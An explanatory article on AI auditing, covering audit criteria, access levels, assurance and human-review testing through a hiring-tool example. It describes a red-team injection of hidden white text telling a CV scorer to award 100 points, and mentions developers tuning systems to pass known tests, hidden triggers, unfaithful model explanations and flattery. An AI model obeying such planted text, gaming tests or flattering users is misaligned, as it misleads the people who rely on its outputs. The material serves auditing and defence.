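# AI auditing roles: decision auditors, bias detection analysts, fairness auditors and red-team engineers

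## What an AI audit is and how the four roles differ

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The word has a settled meaning in accounting, where it comes from, but people who work on AI use it more loosely. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) found it applied to journalists' tests of systems they could access only from outside, companies' checks on their own products before release, and formal examinations by outsiders with full access.

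Four roles cover much of this work. Decision auditors check whether the decisions an automated system makes or supports are correct, lawful, explained and open to appeal. Bias detection analysts measure whether the system treats groups of people differently, and fairness auditors judge whether any differences breach a stated criterion. Red-team engineers attack the system, with permission, to find failures before others do.

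Suppose a software vendor sells an employer a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. The employer interviews everyone who scores 70 or more and rejects the rest by email. Robert Seamans of New York University uses a similar case in *A new frontier*, a Journal of Accountancy article for American accountants. He says a company whose software goes through résumés would want to know that the software does not systematically favour or penalise protected groups.

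### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives a standard definition of an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and determining how far it meets the audit criteria. ISO wrote the guidelines for management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to run itself, but allows their use elsewhere if the auditors have the competence the subject demands.

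*The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes an assurance engagement as a job in which a professional gives a conclusion that others can rely on. It needs a practitioner, a party responsible for the thing being examined, and at least one other user of the report. That user can belong to the same organisation as the responsible party, as when a board wants a check on its own managers.

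For the scoring tool, the auditor might be a testing firm. The auditee, the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines, could be the vendor or the employer. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, expects auditors to examine how a system functions mostly at its developer, and to focus more on governance when they audit businesses that use it. An employer deciding whether to buy the tool, a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer might rely on the report. The evidence would include scores, test results, design documents and interviews.

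An audit depends heavily on its criteria. ICAEW asks that they be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and Lam and colleagues add that they must let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion on evidence the auditor can get. "The tool treats applicants fairly" fails that test, because two competent auditors could look at the same records and disagree about what it means. A criterion that passes is "The score does not change when only the applicant's name changes", because anyone with access to the tool can check it by swapping the names.

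In *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes rules for accountants, distinguishes two levels of assurance that a conclusion can give. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to state an opinion that the subject meets the criteria. With limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material error. A hurried reader can easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance. Consulting provides neither, because an expert who tests the scoring tool and advises the vendor on improvements may help the vendor a lot but gives outsiders no conclusion to rely on.

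### Evaluation, risk assessment, monitoring and certification

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an *evaluation* as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. An audit uses such measurements to give assurance that a claim is true or that a standard is met. Running the scoring tool on ten thousand old applications and reporting how often it agrees with human recruiters is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when someone compares the result with a criterion and reports a conclusion.

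New York City's hiring law blurs this distinction because it requires a "bias audit" of automated hiring and promotion tools but defines that audit as an impartial evaluation. Lam and colleagues, who carry out these audits at the firm BABL AI, developed their own detailed criteria for them.

A *risk assessment* has an open-ended result, such as a ranked list of what could go wrong. An audit, according to Lam and colleagues, must reach a determination, such as pass or fail. When a law requires a risk assessment, the auditor may carry it out or check the vendor's evidence that its own staff did it properly. In both cases, the auditor uses the list of risks as material for the audit and concludes whether the work met the legal requirement.

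*Monitoring* means watching a system while it runs. The employer might set an alert for any week in which the share of applicants reaching interview drops sharply. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the system. They want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions fail, with automated monitoring to catch the change. If the vendor replaces the model inside the scoring tool in March, an audit from February describes a product that the employer no longer uses. Monitoring of this kind is part of the audit, even though it isn't normally called one, because it shows whether the conclusion still holds.

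*Certification* ends in a certificate that an organisation, product or person meets a standard. It overlaps with auditing in the certification audit, which ISO lists among its types of audit. The audit is the checking, after which a certification body may issue a certificate. An audit can also end in a list of breaches and no certificate. The *Glossary of Terms* from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) likewise treats an AI audit as broader than a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that something fulfils specified requirements.

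Not everyone makes these distinctions in the same way. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) confines "audit" to a system's outcomes, mostly after release, and uses "assurance" for work that also examines the system's development and continues throughout its life. That is hard to reconcile with ISO's usage, in which auditors mainly examine an organisation's processes. ForHumanity's *Taxonomy* separates a casual "audit", meaning a deep look into an algorithm, from the "Audit" of the accounting profession. Danielle Supkis Cheek, an executive at the audit-software company Caseware, told the Journal of Accountancy that "AI audit" invites confusion with financial auditors' use of AI. Her company also avoids "assurance", because many places regulate the term, and calls its product an "evaluation report". A report's title is therefore weak evidence of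 what its writers did, and its criteria and conclusion are better guides.

### Internal, second-party and third-party audits

ISO classifies audits by who conducts them. In an internal, or first-party, audit, the organisation checks itself. For the scoring tool, the auditors would be vendor staff who did not build or run it. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation checks it, or sends someone to do so. For example, the employer might inspect the vendor's test records before renewing the contract. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that a government body buying an AI product may require a second-party audit for bias, as some proposed laws on facial recognition have done. A third-party audit comes from an organisation that neither belongs to the auditee nor buys or uses its system, such as a certification body or a regulator.

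Internal auditors usually have access to the data, the code and the people, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. Outside auditors start with more credibility but have to negotiate for access.

A consulting firm hired by the vendor may be called a second-party, external or third-party auditor, depending on the source. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls this a second-party audit because the firm has a contract with the developer, and reserves "third-party" for auditors without one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for auditors hired by the auditee and "third-party" for those who are not, including regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Outsider Oversight* notes that some people would call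 the hired consultant a third party, and that by convention the work of journalists and academics does not count as auditing. Knowing who paid the auditor and what the auditor could see is more useful than knowing the label.

### Four questions about one tool

The four roles ask different questions of the scoring tool, need different evidence and hand over different products.

| Role | Question | Evidence | Product |
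|---|---|---|---|
| Decision auditor | Was this applicant's rejection correct and explained? | The application, the score, the rejection email, notes of any human review | A finding on each case, with any correction |
| Bias detection analyst | Do groups get different results? | Scores and outcomes for many applicants, with each person's group | Results for each group, with a measure of uncertainty |
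| Fairness auditor | Is the difference acceptable? | The analyst's figures, the criterion, evidence of what the job requires | A reasoned judgement that the tool meets or breaches the criterion |
| Red-team engineer | Can someone make the tool fail? | Records of attacks and of the tool's responses | A list of failures, with their severity and the steps to reproduce them |

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the employer invites 200 of the men and 150 of the women. One rejected woman, who scored 64, complains. The decision auditor finds that the software that converts CVs to plain text dropped her last employer, so the tool scored her as if she had three years' less experience. The rejection email also gave her no reason. These findings concern one person, and the remedy is to rescore her application and give her a proper explanation.

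The bias detection analyst works with group figures and does not need the details of any individual case. The tool's selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, is 40% for men and 30% for women, and the analyst works out whether chance could explain a gap of that size. The fairness auditor checks the same two figures against a fairness criterion. If the criterion requires equal selection rates, the tool fails. If it requires equal rates among equally qualified applicants, the auditor cannot judge the tool until someone establishes who was qualified.

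The red-team engineer takes a weak CV, adds a line in white text on a white background telling the tool to award 100 points, and submits it. If the score jumps, the engineer records the exact input and output so that the vendor can repeat the attack after attempting a repair. Four practitioners interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) wanted any report of attacks to include this record and to state how much of the system the testers had covered.

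A system that does well in one role's checks may still do badly in another's. If the CV software dropped employers from men's and women's files equally often, the selection rates could look equal even though the tool wrongly rejected dozens of people.

Not all four roles produce audits in the strict sense. The bias detection analyst's figures are an evaluation until somebody applies a criterion to them. Park and colleagues call red-teaming a form of AI auditing, and it fits ISO's definition best when the testers agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. The testers in Park and colleagues' experiment worked from a list of eight failure types.

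### Job titles and who does the work

None of these job titles is standardised. The British technology trade association techUK, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, names unclear role definitions, missing career paths and the lack of a standard skills framework among the gaps that hold back people in responsible-AI jobs. *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance*, from BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, lists a code of ethics and a skills framework among the tasks for a new consortium.

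"Decision auditor" is the most loosely defined of the four titles. ISO defines an auditor as a person who conducts an audit, and the people who review individual decisions often have job titles that mention neither decisions nor auditing. In one audit of a radiology system, a radiologist and a data scientist did the work of decision auditors when they sat together for hours and read every case in which the AI had failed.

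The jobs also overlap. Park and colleagues interviewed practitioners who worked in responsible AI, AI evaluation, red-teaming or related kinds of risk assessment for online commerce. In their experiment, 71 students each devised attacks on a shopping assistant, decided whether it had failed, rated the severity and wrote the report. Teams are common too. Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY describes an AI auditor and an IT specialist assessing a client's risks together. A small vendor might give all four questions about its scoring tool to one data scientist, but this works as an internal audit only if that person did not build the tool.

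Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* and kept 58 on audits of system integration, meaning how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with the people and surroundings they serve, and with other AI systems. If the CV software loses an employer before the application reaches the scoring model, that is an integration fault. Over half of the 58 documents name no explicit auditor role. Developers take part in the audits in 46.6% of the documents, slightly more than the 44.8% that mention auditors. The documents offer more than 28 approaches for assessing 33 qualities, from technical performance to trust. About two-thirds of the audits are only concepts or proposals (65.5% in the paper's results, "over 66%" in its discussion).

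Only 34.5% of the documents describe a pass-or-fail or similar categorical result, which Lam and colleagues consider essential, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits. Their sample covers one type of audit, comes mainly from academic databases and stops in November 2024, so it probably misses much of what companies and audit firms do. Seven of the documents (12.1%) cover hiring tools.

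## How an audit is carried out, from scope to report

An auditor agrees what to check, learns how the system works, gathers evidence, reports the findings and later returns to see whether the faults have been fixed. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out an early and detailed version of this procedure for AI. Most of them worked at Google, and they designed it for a company's own staff to use before launching a product. Their five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection (gathering documents and records), testing and reflection. They describe the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and think AI development needs to be slowed down in this way.

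An outside auditor takes much the same steps but has to ask for information that an employee could look up. Suppose the employer hires a testing firm to audit the job-application tool as its recruiters use it, and the vendor agrees to cooperate.

### Agreeing the scope and criteria

The scope sets out which system, version, uses and period the audit covers. The testing firm and the employer might agree to cover the current version, applications from January to June, and every step from an applicant's upload to the rejection email. They also write down the criteria, for example that the score changes by no more than one point when only the applicant's name changes, or that the tool reads every employer listed on a CV.

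At this stage, the auditors in Raji and colleagues' process read the product plan and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, which cover who the product could harm and how badly. They hardly work with the system itself. Independent experts and people from marginalised groups take part, because developers cannot always see their own assumptions. The criteria are the company's declared AI principles, which Raji and colleagues use because there is no universal standard, although they acknowledge the complaint that such principles are vague. They also expect engineers to ask how close to equal the results for different groups have to be. This threshold is best set during scoping, because once the results are in, everyone knows which threshold the tool would pass.

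An audit with a narrow scope can produce a report that is accurate but misleading. Suppose the vendor had earlier commissioned an audit of the scoring model alone. The auditors entered clean text, swapped the names and reported that the scores did not change. Their scope excluded the software that converts CVs to plain text, which sometimes loses an employer. A recruiter who reads that independent auditors found no problem will probably assume that they tested the whole product.

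An audit can also mislead if it uses the wrong cut-off. Suppose an employer's pass mark is 70, which 40% of men and 30% of women reach. If the auditors assumed a pass mark of 50, they might correctly report that 80% of men and 78% of women reached it, but they would miss the larger gap at the employer's actual pass mark.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a system, or a simplified version of it, as if it were enough to judge the whole. They want audits of the most advanced AI developers to cover the whole organisation. That would be a lot to ask of a small software vendor, but any auditor can state on the first page of the report what the audit left out and who wanted it left out.

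An audit's scope can also cover the wrong thing. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points out that a company with excellent governance documents can still deploy a biased hiring model, and that an audit of its management system will not catch the bias.

### Mapping, documents and interviews

Next, the auditors map the system. An application goes from the upload page to the CV converter, then to the scoring model, the cut-off, a recruiter and the email system. The map shows who runs each part and who depends on it, including applicants who never learn that software scored them.

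Raji and colleagues begin a *failure modes and effects analysis* here, a method borrowed from aerospace and other safety engineering. The auditors list the ways each part could fail, work out the consequences and decide which failures to test first. For the scoring tool, they might list a case in which the converter drops an employer, the score comes out too low, and a qualified applicant gets a rejection that nobody questions.

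The method can be used on low-risk products as well as dangerous ones. Raji and colleagues illustrate it with two invented examples. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. It fails mostly for people who smile differently, such as some autistic people, and the usual harm is annoyance. The other is a tool that screens reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could end in a child's death.

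The auditors then ask for documents, which for the scoring tool would include a description of the training data, the vendor's own test results, a record of changes, the system logs and any complaints from applicants. Raji and colleagues use a checklist to confirm that the expected documents exist before testing starts. In the photo-booth example, the description of the training data shows that 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, so older customers are an obvious group to test.

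The documents an auditor needs are often missing. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers, who often work on several projects at once, tend to see documentation as slow and optional. Internal auditors can sometimes make the product team write the missing records, or write them themselves, while an outside firm may only be able to report the gap. A record written last week for an auditor is weaker evidence of what the team did two years ago than one written at the time.

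Auditors use interviews to learn what nobody wrote down. Raji and colleagues model theirs on ethnographic fieldwork, because decisions that each made sense to the people who made them can cause problems together. A recruiter might admit that nobody opens applications scoring below 70, although the employer's policy promises a human check of borderline cases. An engineer might remember that the team tested the converter only on single-column CVs.

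The auditors should not accept either person's account without checking it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for auditors who work inside organisations, calls this attitude professional scepticism. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) tell auditors to assess how reliable their information is and to seek more evidence where a statement may be incomplete or false. Here, the logs would show whether recruiters opened the low-scoring applications.

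### How much access the auditor gets

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access to a model. Some involve the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, and its *activations*, the values it computes while processing an input.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Example with the scoring tool |
|---|---|---|
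| Black-box (queries only) | Send inputs and examine the outputs | Submit test applications and read the scores |
| Grey-box (some internals) | Also see limited internal information, such as probabilities or some activations | See the probabilities from which the tool calculates a score |
| White-box (all internals) | Study the weights and activations, calculate how small changes affect the output, and retrain the model | Trace which phrases raise a score |
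| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, internal test results and details of use, ideally with the developer's help | Learn that the model imitates past recruiters' ratings |

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than queries. An AI system can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures or deliberately hidden triggers. They can use queries to prove that a fault exists but, without further assumptions, can't prove its absence with any finite number of them.

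An auditor who can only query a system also can't examine its parts separately. If the vendor removes names before scoring, an auditor who swaps names will see no effect, even if the model penalises some of them. That penalty would affect scores if an update switched the filter off. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the system to pass them. Asking the system to explain its decisions doesn't solve the problem, because a language model's explanations often don't match how it reached them.

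White-box access allows stronger attacks, since an auditor can calculate which change to an input is most likely to cause a failure. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading chatbots of 2023, by first developing them on open models and then trying them on these closed ones. Retraining a model can expose abilities that its developer has suppressed but not removed. In several studies, retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

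Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. If a simple classifier cannot predict from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against this kind of flattery than many harmless conversations. An auditor of the scoring tool could look for the applicant's sex in the same way. The evidence would still not be proof, since a better classifier might find what the first one missed.

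Background information helps auditors choose their tests and trace faults to their causes. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Access to a vendor's internal test results would let a testing firm spend its time on what the vendor had not tried.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* makes a good case that auditors could find more with deeper access to a system. However, it surveys techniques and does not compare audits of the same system with and without that access, so it does not show how much more auditors usually find. Casper and colleagues also call the methods for interpreting a model's internals imperfect.

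*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an informative audit needs, at a minimum, the ability to query the system. Queries give direct evidence about the system, work however its developers built it, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. The two papers differ less than their emphases suggest, because the access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. Queries are enough to test whether swapping names changes the scores of a sample of applications, but not to establish that the model makes no use of an applicant's sex.

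### Objections to deeper access

Developers' main objection is that an auditor could leak the model or the company's trade secrets. A leaked model could help competitors and, if it is a dangerous one, criminals. Casper and colleagues answer with three kinds of protection:

- **Technical:** The auditor's analysis runs on the developer's servers, so the weights never leave. Alternatively, the auditor builds the tests on a mock model and submits them for the developer to run on the real one.
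- **Physical:** The auditor works in a secure room at the developer's site. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.
- **Legal:** Confidentiality clauses, written terms of engagement and conflict-of-interest rules bind the auditor, as they do in financial auditing.

Brundage and colleagues add that a developer could show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, or have an AI system summarise it for them.

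None of this removes the risk of leaks. Some calculations on a model's internals reveal enough to reconstruct its weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should be able to dispute particular requests and have someone adjudicate. They are also unsure whether a developer could hold visiting auditors to secrecy as firmly as it holds its staff. But developers regularly recruit AI researchers from their competitors, so employees may be more likely than auditors to leak.

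Developers are reluctant to give auditors deeper access partly for security reasons and partly because it could expose poor performance or careless risk management, leading to embarrassment or a lawsuit. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI law, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output testing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Developers' worries about leaks are reasonable, but they are a better argument for making access secure than for refusing it.

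### Testing and weighing the evidence

The tests should start with the failures ranked highest in the mapping. For the scoring tool, they would include measuring bias and trying to fool the model. Suppose the firm resubmits 300 randomly chosen past applications with only the names changed, and no score changes by more than a point.

If a new name would shift the score in 1% of applications, the chance of seeing no shift in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no shift is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. If the rate were 0.5%, the chance of the same result would be about 22%, so the firm cannot rule that rate out. With 20,000 applicants a year, it would affect 100 people.

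Many AI systems also give different outputs for the same input. A scoring tool built on a language model might give one application 68 on Monday and 71 on Tuesday, which is the difference between a rejection and an interview. The firm therefore also has to resubmit unchanged applications to measure how much the scores vary. Brown says auditors have not yet settled how many outputs make a sufficient sample for such systems, or how to treat the variation between them.

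Raji and colleagues combine the likelihood of each failure with its severity and rate the risk as high, mid or low. They estimate likelihood from the tests, and severity from the impact assessment and the interviews. Omitting an employer from an applicant's work history might be rare, but the risk would rate high if the error kept qualified people from getting job interviews and nobody noticed.

### Levels of assurance and who does the measuring

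The strength of the conclusion depends on the agreed level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is the higher level but still not a guarantee, the firm would write something like, "In our opinion, changing only the name did not move the score by more than one point." For limited assurance, it would write, "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that changing the name moved the score by more than one point." The firm could support the limited version with interviews, the vendor's test records and a few trials.

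According to Brown, the European Commission requires audits of very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act to provide reasonable assurance. The IIA (2024) also emphasises reasonable assurance in its *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework*, a guide for internal auditors.

Audits also differ in who measures the system. In a *direct engagement*, the auditor does. The testing firm would design the name-swap test, run it and report the result against the criterion. In an *attestation engagement*, someone else measures the system and the auditor checks the result. The vendor might state that names do not affect its scores and hand over its test records. The firm would then check whether the vendor's test was suitable, repeat part of it and look for results the vendor had left out. Either kind of engagement can give reasonable or limited assurance.

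An attestation engagement can save work when the auditee has tested its system well, but the auditor may accept the auditee's choice of what to test. The vendor may have swapped only common English names, and its figures could be accurate for those names without covering others. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and criteria. Auditors have more of that freedom in a direct engagement, but readers then depend on one firm both to measure the system well and to judge its own measurements honestly.

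Even after the type of engagement is chosen, auditors still need criteria to judge against. Brown reports that in the European platform audits, accounting firms handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a risk management process. They struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved, because few suitable criteria existed and each firm had to develop its own. Brown's company, BABL AI, lobbied for this accounting-based approach and has an interest in its success, which makes Brown's report of these difficulties more credible.

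### Findings, replies and repairs

A draft finding sets out the criterion, what the auditors saw, the likely cause and the effect. For the scoring tool, it might say that the converter dropped at least one employer from 11 of 200 two-column CVs, which lowered the applicants' scores. The employer using the tool and the vendor then get a chance to reply. If the vendor shows that three of the 11 files were damaged before anyone uploaded them, the auditors should change the number to eight, but they should not soften their conclusion because the vendor dislikes it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to let companies correct factual errors without giving them undue influence over the conclusions. Auditors can guard against such influence by recording every change to the draft and the reason for it.

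Brundage and colleagues would include the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations in the final report. The board would receive the full report, while the public might see a summary or a version without the sensitive parts. Casper and colleagues add that readers need to know the auditors' methods and access. For example, a finding of no hidden use of the applicant's sex is much weaker evidence if the auditors could only submit queries.

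In Raji and colleagues' reflection stage, the auditors and engineers draw up a plan for repairs. For the photo booth, they might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off until the customer turns it on. For the child-abuse tool, the company might stop the project. The auditors also keep a *design history file*, an idea from medical devices. It collects records of how the team built and checked the product, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions.

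After the vendor repairs the converter, the testing firm should check it on the eight original CVs and on new ones, since the vendor might have fixed only the examples it saw. The firm should also repeat some tests that the tool passed earlier, because a change to one part of an AI system can alter its behaviour elsewhere. Neither step helps the people the tool has already rejected, so the employer would still need to find and rescore their applications.

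### What internal auditors can see and what they may not say

Under the IIA's standards, internal auditors have unrestricted access to the data and records they need. Raji and colleagues point out that outside auditors often see only a model's outputs, not its training data or earlier versions. Internal auditors can also act before launch, when a fault is cheaper to repair and has not yet harmed any applicant.

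Most internal audit functions (77%) include AI assessments in their audit plans, according to Loupe's *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (2026). The IIA's AI framework covers an organisation's AI strategy and its controls over data, algorithms and cybersecurity, and includes a starter checklist. The IIA's *Engagement Planning* (2026) explains how to set an audit's objectives and scope according to risk. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) describes newer questionnaires for managers, audit committees and boards.

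The IIA's guidance is broader than Raji and colleagues' procedure, which follows a single product through its development. An internal auditor at the vendor could use the guidance to ask who approves changes to the scoring tool, and the procedure to examine the tool itself.

Internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. The IIA's standards are meant to limit this risk. They presume that auditors lack objectivity when giving assurance on work they were responsible for in the previous 12 months, so an engineer who built the CV converter could not move to internal audit and approve it the next month. They also treat hiding or playing down findings as discreditable conduct.

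The standards are stricter about speaking to outsiders. Internal auditors must not disclose confidential information to unauthorised people unless they have a legal or professional duty to. If they find that a senior manager has broken the organisation's ethical rules, the head of internal audit should tell the board. Internal auditors must report a breach of the law to someone with the authority to act, which may be a regulator if the law specifies one. If an internal auditor at the vendor discovered the converter fault, they could tell the board everything, but could tell the employer or the wrongly rejected applicants only with permission or a legal or professional duty to disclose it.

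## Decision auditing: checking what a system decided about individual people

A decision auditor examines one decision about one person, such as the rejection of the woman whose application scored 64 because the CV converter dropped her last employer. Before checking a decision, the auditor has to settle who made it. The vendor might say that its tool only produces a score and the employer decides, while the employer might say that it only followed the score.

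### When a score counts as a decision

The case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had assessed her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of the method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

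The case turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret that article. It applies when three conditions hold together:

- there is a decision;
- the decision rests solely on automated processing;
- it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

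The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the third condition, the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court therefore held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a decision.

Under a narrower reading, the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank would have owed her one but would generally have lacked the information to give it.

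Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone complains. It makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

The GDPR's preamble gives recruiting without human intervention as an example of automated decision-making, so an EU employer that automatically rejects everyone scoring below 70 is making automated decisions. Whether the vendor is making them too depends on how strongly the employer draws on the scores, which an auditor can measure by counting how often recruiters depart from them. Suppose 650 applicants score below 70 and recruiters are free to interview any of them. The vendor will struggle to argue that it merely advises if they interview two, but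 will have a much better argument if they interview 200. The Court set no percentage, so for numbers in between, the auditor should report the figure and leave the legal conclusion to a lawyer.

Decision auditing also covers systems outside Article 22. A tool that ranks applications for a recruiter who reads them all still influences who gets an interview.

### What the person is entitled to know

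The same court's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a mobile operator that refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency then gave her information, including a score, that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly, but CK was still trying to enforce that ruling more than five years later.

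The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

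An auditor needs more information than the customer does. An expert appointed by the Austrian court listed the personal data used, the formula, the value given to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To check that this information was true, the expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. Most of this would be useless to a customer trying to get a phone, but an auditor would ask for something close to it.

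With such material, the auditor can test the explanation. If the vendor tells the rejected applicant that two more years of experience would have taken her past 70, the auditor adds two years to her file and runs it through the system again. CK's case is a good reason to do this, since the explanation she received did not match the assessment that kept her from getting the contract.

### Reconstructing one case

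To reconstruct a decision, the auditor collects what existed on the day the system made it. The applicant's file might look like this:

| Part of the decision | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Her uploaded CV and the text that reached the model | The converter dropped her last employer |
| Model version | The vendor's release records and a stored copy of the model | The version in use that day gives her 64 again |
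| Rule applied | The employer's settings and written policy | The cut-off was 70 in both |
| Human reviewer's part | Logs of who opened which file and when | A recruiter approved 120 rejections at once and opened none of them |
| Reason given | The rejection email | It contains no reason |
| Route of appeal | The instructions to applicants, and a trial appeal | Replies go to the vendor, which cannot change the decision |

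The auditor then corrects the input, keeps everything else the same and runs the application again. If she now scores 73, the lost employer is why she didn't get the interview. If she scores 67, she would have missed the cut-off anyway, but the auditor still records as findings that she was given no reason and had no working appeal. When the tool's scores vary from run to run, the auditor has to run both versions enough times to see whether the difference holds.

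Sometimes the vendor has overwritten the old model, and the current one gives her 71. The auditor can't tell whether the original score was wrong or the model has changed. The auditor then reports that nobody can reconstruct the decision, which also means the employer cannot properly defend it on appeal.

Auditors can miss other faults if they stop at the first one that explains the outcome. In this file, a recruiter who opened the CV might have noticed the missing job, and a working appeal could have corrected the score within a week. Repairing only the converter would leave the next error just as likely to go uncorrected.

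### Testing whether human review is real

California has also restricted decisions that software makes alone. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act of 2026". *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes it as a ban on relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss a worker. *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (the law firm WilmerHale, 2026) reports that the state's labour federation sponsored the bill and that CalChamber, a business group, opposed it, citing overly broad definitions and undefined standards.

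The complaint about standards is partly valid for any ban on relying "solely" on software, because that word doesn't specify how much a human has to do. For example, the recruiter who approved 120 rejections with one click did take part in those decisions. An auditor can at least determine whether such a person affects the results.

The *override rate* is the share of the tool's recommendations that reviewers change. Suppose recruiters review 6,500 of the tool's rejections over a year and reverse 13, or 0.2%. That could mean the recruiters accept rejections without properly checking them, or that the tool is rarely wrong. To find out, the auditor has to recheck a random sample of the rejections independently. If 5% of the sample is wrong, the tool made about 325 errors that year. Even if all 13 reversals were right, the recruiters caught only about 4% of those errors.

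Time per case is easier to measure. A recruiter who gets through 600 rejections in six hours spends an average of 36 seconds on each, which is not enough to read a CV. But the recruiter could have divided the time sensibly, spending ten seconds on each of 550 clear cases and about five minutes on each of the other 50. The auditor should check how the time was spread and whether the recruiter opened the documents at all.

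The most direct way to test whether recruiters catch the tool's errors is to plant some. The auditor puts, say, 20 strong applications with wrongly low scores into the review queue and counts how many the recruiters catch. If they catch three, their catch rate for such errors is about 15%. If they miss all 20, their true catch rate is probably below 14%, since at that rate they would have only about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) of missing every one. The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones, and the recruiters shouldn't know which applications were planted. If the auditor alters real applications, someone must also make sure that no real applicant is rejected because of the test.

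Recruiters can also judge some applications without seeing the tool's score. If they agree with the tool far less often than when they can see it, the score is probably influencing their decisions. It also matters what happens when a recruiter disagrees with the tool. Recruiters who need a manager's permission for each reversal will make few of them, however carefully they read.

### How many decisions to check

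Reconstructing one case can show how a decision went wrong, but not how often decisions go wrong. To estimate how often, the auditor checks a random sample of decisions and uses the same arithmetic as in the name-swap test. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* random cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an error affects 1% of decisions, an auditor who checks 299 random cases has a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. For the same chance, the auditor needs to check only 59 cases if the error affects 5% of decisions, but 2,995 if it affects 0.1%. The number of cases needed is roughly three divided by the error rate.

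This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who notices only half of them needs 598 cases instead of 299, so spending longer on each case may be better than adding more.

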